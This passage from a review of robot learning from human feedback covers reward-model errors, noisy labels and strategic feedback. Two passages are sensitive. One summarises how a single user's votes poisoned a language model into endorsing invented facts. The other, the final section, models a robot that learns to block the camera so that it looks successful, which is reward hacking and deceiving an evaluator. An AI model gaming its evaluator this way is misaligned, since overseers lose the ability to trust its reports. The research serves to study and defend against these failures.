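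The evaluators were much worse at following an attempt from moment to moment, especially when something went wrong. Given a whole video in order, GPT-6.1 Sol caught only 24% of the setbacks, though 74% of those it reported were real. RynnValue-4B, a specialised model, caught 51%, but only 15% of those it reported were real. In one video, the robot knocked over a bookshelf it had been filling. Five of the nine evaluators shown lowered their scores, but two gave a higher score at the end than before the bookshelf fell.

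The evaluators have two other weaknesses as replacements for a live teacher. They often failed to notice when an object was placed in the wrong spot, which looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. And when the camera didn't show enough to decide, none of them could report that, whereas a person in the room could walk around the table and look. Most of the evaluators that compared two images still reported progress when neither image contained any evidence about the task.

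A common test misses these problems because it checks whether scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts. A model could pass perfectly by scoring elapsed time and ignoring the video. Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how it is used. Choosing which recordings to imitate requires only a good ranking, while training a policy against the scores is the use most sensitive to errors.

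Reward models misjudge behaviour partly because their training data contains too few failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour, poor execution and shortcuts that human evaluators would mark down. Even a modest amount of real data on bad behaviour improved the models' agreement with people.

### Opening the wrong drawer

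A policy that keeps training against a frozen reward model may learn behaviour that the model overrates, which is called over-optimisation. True performance usually falls while the reward model's scores keep rising. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case that is harder to notice because true performance rises too.

A simulated robot with a diffusion policy had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed after opening the upper drawer instead. The researchers then trained it with different rewards:

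| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own check of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's check in 10.0%. The 14-point gap between the two rewards is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

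In a test beforehand, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had barely moved any drawer. When the robot had moved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The earlier formula for the best policy close to the reference explains why both outcomes grew. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well above the attempts it can replace. Suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.75 and other failures 0.2. These numbers are only an illustration, with starting probabilities of 17%, 14% and 69%:

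| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 77% | 23% | below 1% |

Although the reward model ranks success highest, the robot opens the wrong drawer more often than it did at the start, even under strong optimisation. The good success rate hides this error. A live teacher would probably notice it and say "bad", although robots can learn to fool a live judge too.

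This reasoning needs only attempts from the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict which of three block arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise them in the other two. They also found a repair that required no new human labels. Before scoring an attempt, the software redrew the images so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its original position. With that change, Robometer training raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair works for this particular error, but a developer has to know about the error before applying it.

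### Refreshing the reward model

A more general answer is to keep asking people about the policy's current behaviour. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy practised while people compared its latest clips and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The rate of questions roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled.

Developers of language models often do this in rounds. They train the reward model, optimise the policy against it, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and start again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the LLaMA models as examples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that needs fewer new comparisons because it mixes a batch of pairs from the current model with older stored data.

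Torne and colleagues worked in rounds with a real Franka arm. People compared recorded attempts on criteria they named themselves, such as speed or care with the plates. The reward model learned a separate score for each criterion, and the policy took those scores as extra inputs, much as RECAP's policy takes "Advantage: positive". The updated robot then made new attempts for people to compare. For one task, moving toast to a plate, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels.

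Across four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each, this method did 38 percentage points better than the next-best one. But the comparison methods that used a single overall preference trained the policy the same way, so the gain supports asking about separate criteria but doesn't show how much the refreshing contributed.

Refreshing also makes training less predictable. Ji and Chen warn that learning can become unstable when the policy and the reward model change together, because each is adapting to the other. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to every learning signal. They also tried updating the policy from fresh comparisons without a reward model, which performed much worse. At least for language models, live feedback therefore seems to work better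 with a reward model than without one.

A frozen reward model can still help decide when a person should look. Liang and colleagues describe Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer to decide when to request human intervention. This would let a person supervise a robot without watching it constantly, but they wouldn't be alerted to setbacks that Robometer missed.

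## What happens when the feedback is wrong?

A live teacher can keep up with a changing robot, but a teacher who is tired or has a poor view can also mislead it. Label noise is feedback that differs from what the teacher would say on careful reflection. Some of it is random. For example, a tired person may press the wrong button after one grasp in ten, whatever the grasp was. An algorithm can average out these random errors. Systematic errors accumulate because the teacher keeps giving the same wrong answer to the same kind of behaviour.

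| Cause | Example with the mug | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or inattention | The teacher presses "good" while looking at a phone | Mostly random |
| Hidden view | The arm blocks the view of a finger dipping into the coffee | Systematic for certain grasps |
| Wrong moment | The software credits a late "bad" to the next grasp | Systematic if the delay is always similar |
| Drifting standards | A grasp earns "good" on Monday and "bad" on Friday | Systematic over time |
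| Disagreement | One owner wants the handle, the other the rim | Systematic for each teacher |

When people disagree or their standards drift, each answer may still be right by the standard that person held at the time. These differences act as noise when an algorithm assumes that all the answers came from a single fixed standard.

### The cost of random slips

Write "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and let $f$ be the label the teacher means to give. If a share $p$ of the labels flips at random, the average label the robot receives is

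$$(1-p)f + p(-f) = (1-2p)f$$

When 30% of labels are flipped, the average signal falls to 40% of its original size. In the mug example, COACH's average first update adds 0.32 to the preference for the handle when the teacher is always right, and 0.13 when 30% of the labels are wrong. The individual updates are as large as before, but more of them cancel out.

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. To make up for a signal 0.4 times as large, the robot therefore needs 1/0.4², or about six times as many labels:

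| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25× |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

At 30%, a lesson that would take 20 minutes with a faultless teacher takes about two hours.

In the simulations in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a learner that received feedback at every step mastered its tasks whenever the simulated teacher was wrong less than half the time. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested a neural-network version of COACH on balancing a pole on a cart, with a program as the teacher. Given unlimited feedback, this version learned slowly even when 40% of the labels were flipped. With limited feedback, which is all that someone teaching a robot at home can give, its performance deteriorated and it lost some of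 what it had learned.

### More labels, more confidence in the wrong answer

Suppose the teacher always presses the button they mean to press but can't see the far side of the mug. When the robot grasps the rim and dips a finger in the coffee, the teacher presses "good" 80% of the time.

The effect is easy to calculate for Advise, the algorithm by Griffith and colleagues that counts right and wrong answers. If the teacher's accuracy is set at 80%, each "good" multiplies the odds that a grasp is right by four, and each "bad" divides them by four. Ten rim grasps typically bring eight "good" and two "bad", which puts the odds at 4,096 to 1 in favour of the rim. After 20 grasps, the odds are about 17 million to 1. A teacher with a clear view who made random mistakes 20% of the time would produce equally strong odds against the rim.

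Half of the robot's first attempts are rim grasps, so about 40% of all its early labels would be wrong. Unlimited feedback made up for the same error rate in the pole-balancing experiment. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless we also know which kinds of attempts are mislabeled.

### How often do people misjudge robots?

Yu and colleagues had people judge the same robot clips twice, which gives a rough estimate of how often people make random mistakes. People's binary answers agreed 76.3% of the time. If each answer flips independently with probability $p$, two answers agree with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, so $p$ is about 14%. By the formula above, the robot would need roughly 1.9 times as many labels. But this method can't detect systematic errors, because a person who makes the same mistake twice gives matching answers.

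Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured errors in human feedback against a known right answer in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and gave feedback by pushing it onto a better path whenever they thought it needed help. Participants believed the arm was learning, but it followed a script. Without their corrections, it would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

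| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. They had expected people to trust the good robot too much and miss its failures. As with the virtual dogs, people's errors depended on the robot's record, so the noise in their feedback would change as a real robot improved.

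These miss rates matter for methods such as HAPO, which treat the absence of a takeover as approval. Given how often each robot was heading for failure, the rates imply that about a quarter of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 1% of the good robot's. The paper reports 4% and 7%, which don't fit its other figures. If the miss rates are right, the absence of a takeover is least reliable as a sign of approval early in training, when the robot still fails often.

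People also overlook some failures. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos online of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the people who saw this thought the robot had succeeded. Participants also bet money on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Their confidence in the robot fell by 3.4 points on a scale from −5 to +5 after it fumbled the bottle, but rose by 0.2 after it threw away the thermos.

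Each video had about 30 viewers, so the evidence that different failures affected confidence differently was weak. The misread thermos is still a clear example of a systematic error, and it resembles the wrong drawer that Robometer overrated. Smoothly moving the wrong object can evidently mislead both people and reward models.

Trained raters with written criteria are much more consistent. In *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take computers apart, two raters relabelled sets of 100 cases. They agreed on all 100 when the label was "success", on 98 when it was "wrong location" and on 93 when it was "near". In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 85%. Agreement doesn't prove that the raters were right, but it shows that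 clear criteria can remove most random noise.

Feedback inferred from faces can be unreliable. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a study in which 17 people watched 20 short videos of someone talking to a robot and judged whether the robot had made a mistake. Their answers were checked against mistakes that the people in the videos had reported with a button. The 17 observers agreed no more often than chance would predict. If people can't read these reactions from the face and body alone, a robot that treats a frown as "bad" will collect a lot of noisy feedback.

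### Everyday feedback to chatbots

Robot studies recruit their teachers and ask them to pay attention. Chatbot users don't have to, and most don't press the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a chat tool for software developers gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) suggests that users rarely rate answers because doing so does almost nothing to help them finish their own task. It looks instead for indirect signs of dissatisfaction, such as a follow-up sent too quickly for the user to have read the answer.

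Comments in the conversation are more common than button presses, but they are hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, criticism or neither. Two annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to label messages automatically, matched the human labels only 55% of the time.

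Even correctly identified praise can reinforce the wrong behavior. Praise was rare, and the requests that drew it were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) filters the feedback because users also often react negatively when a model correctly refuses. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled, so they can't explain most of the criticism. But the errors they cause are systematic, so collecting more conversations won't remove them.

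Liu and colleagues also found that simply training a model toward praised answers and away from criticized ones could make it worse. To use what the criticism said, they had a stronger model write new answers that addressed it. Training on these answers helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Estimating who is reliable

One remedy is to learn how far to trust each teacher. Advise needs to know in advance how often the teacher is right. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate this figure while the robot learns, by comparing the teacher's answers with what the task's ordinary rewards suggest. If a teacher has called an action "good" $h^+$ times and "bad" $h^-$ times, the estimate is

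$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

where $P_1$ is the current probability that the action is right and $P_0$ the probability that it is wrong. Suppose spilled coffee has already made the robot 90% sure that rim grasps are wrong, and the teacher has said "good" to eight of them and "bad" to two. The first estimate of $C$ is (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2)/10, or 0.26. The algorithm then uses this estimate to update the probabilities and repeats the calculation, which soon brings $C$ down to about 0.2.

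In a small version of Pac-Man, the algorithm estimated how often each of eight simulated teachers was right. The true rates ranged from 20% to 90%, and the estimates converged to them. A teacher who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the algorithm could reverse the answers of the first once it had estimated that they were usually wrong.

The method gives each teacher a single reliability score, averaged over all situations. Someone who judges handles perfectly and rims badly gets a middling score, so the robot trusts their feedback too little on handles and too much on rims. A teacher who wants something different also looks unreliable, and the algorithm may reverse their sincere answers.

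### Checking feedback against results

REPaIR, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, judges the feedback on each action separately. After every attempt, it records the total task reward. For each combination of situation, action and feedback, it keeps the highest total so far, $R_{\max}$, and compares it with the lowest and highest of these records:

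$$t = \frac{R_{\max} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

This $t$ is the trust in a "good" rating, and $1-t$ is the trust in a "bad" one. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

Suppose the records range from −10 to 90, and the robot never earned more than 10 when it grasped the rim. A "good" for grasping the rim then has a trust of 0.2, and a "bad" has a trust of 0.8. With the thresholds the researchers used for Advise in simulation (0.05 and 0.35), REPaIR would discard the "good" and keep the "bad".

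The test of REPaIR used a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins. The feedback was wrong in a fixed set of situations, so the errors were systematic. The experiment added REPaIR to Advise and to two versions of TAMER that also learn from task rewards, and compared each combination with the original algorithm at about ten levels of trust in the teacher. At most levels of feedback quality, REPaIR matched or beat the majority of these settings. But when all the feedback was right, it did worse than at least half of the settings for the two TAMER versions, because it sometimes discarded correct feedback.

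REPaIR was also tested on a real arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The teacher was an object detector, which reported whether the gripper was getting closer. The arm completely hid the cup in a quarter of the positions, so the detector had the same problem as a teacher with a blocked view. Over five runs per method, REPaIR scored 1,788 on a measure of total reward, compared with 1,680 for Advise with high trust and 1,027 with low trust. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

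REPaIR assumes that the task reward is correct. The cup robot received its reward when something stopped its gripper from closing fully. It would also receive the reward for grasping a mug of coffee by the rim and spilling the drink, and REPaIR could then discard a teacher's justified feedback of "bad".

### Filtering, asking again and reshaping the learning rule

Li, Das and Taylor's CANDERE-COACH method looks for suspicious labels without using a task reward. A small classifier first learns from a few dozen labels known to be correct. It then predicts the label for each new piece of feedback. The algorithm keeps the labels that fit the predictions best, reverses some of those that fit worst and ignores the others. Both the policy and the classifier learn from the kept and reversed labels.

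With 30% of labels flipped, this method worked well in all three simulated tasks and clearly beat ordinary COACH. At 40%, it still performed best but no longer reliably landed a simulated spacecraft. The algorithm was given the error rate in advance, and the errors were purely random. A classifier could catch the hidden-view problem only if its trusted examples included rim grasps that someone had judged from the other side of the table. Without them, it would learn that rim grasps are fine and might change the occasional correct "bad" to "good".

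Asking the teacher again is a simpler way to catch slips. If a teacher errs at random 30% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time. To avoid tiring the teacher, the robot can ask only when it is unsure what to do. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) measures this uncertainty by the policy's entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. For the mug, the starting probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 have an entropy of 1.03, which falls to 0.39 once the robot chooses the handle 90% of the time. A robot that asks only when the entropy is above 0.7 would ask at first and then stop.

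Seraj and colleagues report that this improved learning with few questions, even when their simulated experts were often wrong. Their tasks involved choosing labels for items in data sets, so the result may not transfer to robots. A robot that has wrongly become sure of the rim also has low entropy, so it would stop asking when it most needs an answer.

A designer can also make the learning more tolerant of imprecise input. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Mehta, 2025) describes a method called StROL that does this for physical corrections. In one example, an arm carries a cup past a laptop, and the person wants it either to go straight or to keep clear of the laptop. StROL changes the learning rule so that the robot infers the intended task from a wide range of pushes, including clumsy ones. Mehta tested it in simulations and with 12 people teaching a real arm. StROL requires the designer to know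 roughly which tasks a person might have in mind, and a push that clearly points to the wrong task will still mislead the robot.

### RoDiF: keeping policies that fail a few tests

Vatsa and colleagues designed RoDiF for diffusion policies that learn from comparisons, some of them wrong, rather than from single "good" or "bad" answers. RoDiF calculates a movement's implicit reward by adding up the log ratios for all the denoising steps. A policy is consistent with a comparison if it assigns the preferred movement the higher implicit reward.

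Every possible policy can be thought of as a point in a large space. Each comparison divides that space into policies that are consistent with it and policies that aren't. If every comparison is right, the policy the person wants is consistent with all of them, and the algorithm can safely discard the rest of the space. If even one comparison is wrong, the algorithm discards the policy the person wants.

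With three grasps, there are six possible rankings. Suppose a person prefers the handle to the body and the body to the rim, but mistakenly says that the rim beats the handle. No ranking agrees with all three answers. If the algorithm accepts any ranking that agrees with at least two, three rankings remain, including the right one. Accepting some disagreement keeps a mistake from eliminating the right ranking, but the algorithm then needs more comparisons to identify it.

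RoDiF applies this idea with a tolerance $\gamma$, an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. It looks for policies that agree with at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the $N$ comparisons. Vatsa and colleagues prove that the wanted policy passes this test as long as the true share of errors is no higher than $\gamma$, whichever labels are wrong. To train a network, they replace the strict count with a smooth one. Leaving out two scaling constants, the loss is

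$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i) - (1-\gamma)N\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the implicit reward of the preferred movement minus that of the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each comparison contributes a vote between 0 and 1. When the votes add up to more than the required number, the pressure to win over the remaining comparisons fades.

The derivative shows why wrong labels do less harm than in DPO. DPO pushes hardest on the comparisons that the policy disagrees with most, whereas RoDiF mostly gives up on them:

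| Policy's probability for the labelled winner | Strength of DPO's push | Strength of RoDiF's push (before a factor shared by all labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Suppose the robot has learned from many comparisons to favour the handle, and one wrong label favours the rim. DPO puts more and more weight on that label, while RoDiF puts less and less.

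People usually compare whole attempts, so RoDiF assumes that each action in the preferred attempt is better than the corresponding action in the other. This is often untrue, for example when the better attempt starts with a fumble. Even a correct comparison can produce some wrong votes, which count toward the errors RoDiF can tolerate.

### Up to 30% wrong comparisons

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks. The starting policies could do each task in several ways, and the comparisons favoured one of them. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way:

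| Task and preferred behaviour | Before | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, passing on the left | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Push two blocks to their targets in a chosen order | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks, red before blue | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a hollow box, pushing from inside | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack three blocks in a chosen order | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

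Wrong labels did little harm in most tasks, although RoDiF taught the sorting order poorly even when every label was correct. Training mostly preserved the robot's ability to finish the task. Success in the obstacle task rose from 78% to 84% with 30% wrong labels, while success in the pushing task fell from 58% to 54%. In the alignment task, the robot rarely succeeded (5% before training and 8% afterwards), so its preferred behaviour there has little practical value.

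Plain DPO did about as well as RoDiF with correct labels but worse as errors increased. In the obstacle task, with 30% wrong labels, RoDiF behaved in the preferred way 84% of the time, compared with 71% for CPO, the best of three other methods. CPO was as steady under noise as RoDiF, but had scored only 69% with perfect labels. RoDiF's advantage over CPO therefore comes from learning the preference better, even from correct labels.

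The researchers simulated the errors by sorting recorded attempts into preferred and non-preferred behaviour, pairing each preferred attempt with each non-preferred one, and reversing the preference in a random share of the pairs. The obstacle task had 20 attempts of each kind, giving 400 pairs. With 30% reversed, each preferred attempt was still marked as better in about 14 of its 20 comparisons, so correct pairs outnumbered wrong ones. But a person who misread one attempt could have got all 20 of its comparisons wrong.

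In the obstacle and pushing tasks, the researchers also set $\gamma$ according to the error rate they had created, a rate nobody would know with a real teacher. For the other three tasks they used a more realistic fixed value of 0.45. The experiments therefore give good evidence that RoDiF withstands random errors in simulation, but they don't test the kinds of mistakes people made with the thermos.

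### Would it work for single answers?

Feedback of "good" or "bad" can also define a cut. "Good" could keep the policies whose implicit reward for a movement is above some reference level, and "bad" could keep those whose reward is below it. The algorithm could then count votes as before.

KTO already has part of this protection. Its loss levels off, so a mistaken "bad" label has little effect on a grasp that the policy has come to favour strongly. But KTO has no tolerance setting that stops the updates once enough labels agree.

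The reference level is the main difficulty, because a label on a single answer depends on how strict the teacher is. A teacher whose standards rise can mislabel a week of answers, and the share of wrong labels could then exceed any reasonable tolerance. A practical version would probably have to estimate a separate reference level for each teacher and update it over time.

Neither version solves the problem of the hidden view. Suppose that, because of the hidden view, the rim wins every comparison it appears in, and these comparisons make up 40% of the labels. With $\gamma = 0.45$, the policy the person wants passes the test because it agrees with the other 60%. A policy that prefers the rim also passes because it agrees with all of them, so the algorithm has no basis in the labels for choosing the right policy. A second camera, or a teacher who walks around the table, would provide the missing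 information.

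## What happens when the person or the robot games the feedback?

A teacher who can't see the far side of the mug gives wrong answers by accident, but people can also give wrong answers on purpose. Feedback is strategic when a person chooses it for its effect on what the robot learns, rather than as a sincere judgment of what the robot did. The robot can cause a similar problem, because an algorithm that reinforces whatever earns approval also reinforces behaviour that only looks good.

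Good teachers also think about the effect of their feedback, for example when they praise a clumsy first attempt. But a teacher's strategy could still work if the teacher explained it to the robot, whereas misreporting works only if the algorithm treats the answer as accurate.

### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose two people share a robot that carries things around the house. One wants it to drive at 0.4 metres per second and the other at 0.8. The robot drives at the average of their answers, 0.6. If the person who wants 0.8 asks for 1.0 instead, the robot speeds up to 0.7, which is closer to what that person wants.

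The other person can exaggerate too. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and they ask for 0, the average falls to 0.5. Neither can now get a better result by changing their own answer. The person who started exaggerating ends up with a slower robot than if both had been honest.

With three or more people, the robot can use the median, the middle answer, instead. Suppose a third person wants 0.5. The table shows what happens when the person who wants 0.8 changes their answer:

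| Answer from the person who wants 0.8 | Average of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Exaggerating no longer helps, because 0.8 is already above the median and a higher answer doesn't change it. This person can move the median only by answering below 0.5, which makes the robot even slower. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, as long as each person has one ideal speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it.

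The median removes the incentive to lie by ignoring how far away the other answers are. If two people want a speed of 0.8 and a third, who is unsteady on their feet, wants 0.2, the robot drives at 0.8 however frightened the third person is. With only two people, there is no middle answer. The robot could always take the lower one, which also removes the incentive to lie, but then the person who wants the slower speed always gets their way.

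People can also misreport with a "good" or "bad" button. Suppose one owner of the mug robot likes handle grasps best but finds body grasps acceptable, while the other owner prefers the body. If the first owner answers honestly before the other gives any feedback, the handle gets a probability of 0.35 and the body 0.53, by the earlier formula for the best policy close to the reference (with β = 0.5). If the first owner instead calls the body grasp "bad", the handle rises to 0.65 and the body falls to 0.13, but the rim, which neither owner wants, also rises from 0.12 to 0.22.

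### The price of honest answers

Most robot behaviour involves more than one number. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of people who compare recorded behaviours. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people may answer as if their weights were different. A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

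One of their proofs uses an example that is easy to put in household terms. A robot can clean in one of two ways:

| | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle cleaning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast cleaning | 0.75 | 0 |

One person cares only about speed and the other only about quietness. If both are honest, gentle cleaning has a total value of 1.0 and fast cleaning 0.75, so the robot cleans gently. Now suppose the person who cares about speed pretends to dislike quietness as much as the other person likes it. The two weights for quietness cancel out, which leaves gentle cleaning with 0.5 and fast cleaning with 0.75, so the robot cleans fast. The person who lied gains 0.25, and the other loses the 0.5 they would have got from gentle cleaning and gets nothing from fast cleaning.

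Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But with $k$ people, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, which is a fifth for a household of five. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The median speed avoids this result only because everyone's preferences have a single peak along one line.

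To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for approximate honesty. Their method works in three steps:

1. It estimates each person's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature separately.
3. It picks the policy that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones within the uncertainty.

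The key assumption is that the robot can adjust each feature independently of the others. In the cleaning example it can't, because cleaning faster makes more noise, so a person could get faster cleaning by lying about quietness. If the robot could combine any speed with any noise level, the person would gain nothing from that lie.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper's two guarantees are

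$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of average benefit} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per person. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are smaller when the recorded behaviours cover more of what the robot could do. Four times as many comparisons halve what a person can gain by lying. Adding people shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second, so a larger group also needs more answers from each member.

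These mathematical results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, independent features. Real robots usually have to trade speed against noise, safety or care, so their features are not independent. The method is therefore more useful as a guide to when lying is advantageous than as a finished solution for a shared robot.

### Raters who want influence

The median works for people who care about the robot's speed, but it can fail if they care about being listened to. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model raters who estimate how likely one answer is to be better than another and want as much weight as possible in the combined estimate. They compare them to weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to have more influence on a joint forecast. If the system uses the median, each rater tries to guess the middle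 estimate, so they can all settle on the same number even if none of them believes it.

Hao and Duan's solution is to reweight the raters after each round, once it is known which answer was really better. If a rater reported the probability $q$ and the outcome was $p$ (1 or 0), their weight changes to

$$w \leftarrow w\,\big(1 - \alpha\,(q-p)^2\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the error is averaged over all the questions in the round. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that the first answer is better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 1.0 to sound more certain gives 0.30. No other report does better than 0.7, so honesty keeps the most weight.

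They also prove that the system gradually catches up with the most accurate rater. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round is ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. With plain averaging or the median, the average shortfall doesn't go away. Their simulations support this, but they used randomly generated raters and opinions.

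The method depends on learning the truth afterwards. A robot could use these weights for people who predict spills, because it can check whether a grasp spilled the coffee. But it has no way to check whether 0.4 or 0.8 is the "correct" speed for a shared home. If the weights were used for that kind of question, someone with unusual but sincere tastes would look inaccurate and lose influence.

### One person's votes

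*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single dishonest user can influence a model that a company trains on feedback from many customers. The researchers used two open language models of about 7 billion parameters. They simulated a user who could only write to the model and vote on its answers, then trained the model on these votes together with ordinary feedback.

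The votes changed the model for everyone. In a multiple-choice test, the share of answers that endorsed an invented fact rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely moved, so a routine check would probably have missed the change. The effect was weaker in free-form answers. Invented facts appeared there only when hostile votes made up a large part of the data, though the model did learn an insecure programming habit. Training with DPO instead of KTO also produced a smaller effect.

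The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share, which is the most important result for anyone designing a defence. False answers remained common even when ordinary examples outnumbered hostile ones by a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because hostile votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. Similarly, a million ratings of laundry folding might do little to offset a few hundred ratings of how a robot hands someone a knife.

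A cap on each user's influence should therefore limit how many votes one person can cast on the same kind of behaviour. Limiting their share of all votes would allow more hostile votes as the company grew. But a cap also limits the influence of the one customer who keeps reporting a real danger, and a person with several accounts can get around it. Fake accounts can shift the median too. If the person who wants 0.8 registers two fake users, the answers become 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the median rises to 0.8.

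None of this has been shown on a robot. It would apply to robots if a company trained one policy on feedback from many homes, a user could get their own robot to produce the behaviour they wanted to promote, and few other people rated similar situations. If a robot learns only from its own household, one person's votes can't affect strangers' robots. But each member of a small household has a large share of the votes, so a cap can't do much.

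### Learning to look successful

A robot can also game its teacher without intending to deceive. Suppose the mug robot reaches for the mug in 90% of attempts and succeeds in half of those. In the other 10%, it holds its gripper in front of the camera, which makes it look as if it is holding the mug. The teacher, watching on a screen, approves every real success and 90% of the fake ones.

The approval rate is 50% for reaching and 90% for blocking the view. If these rates serve as the rewards in the formula for the best policy close to the reference, with β = 0.1, the results are:

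| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the mug | 90% | 14% |
| Blocks the view | 10% | 86% |
| Teacher approves | 54% | 84% |
| Robot really holds the mug | 45% | 7% |

The teacher sees a robot that has improved a great deal. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives a general definition of the problem. If $J(\pi)$ is how well a policy really does and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is how well it seems to do to someone who sees only part of each attempt, the evaluation error is

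$$\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Training on the teacher's approval raises $J_{\text{obs}}$, either by improving the robot's work or by increasing the error. The approval alone doesn't show which has happened.

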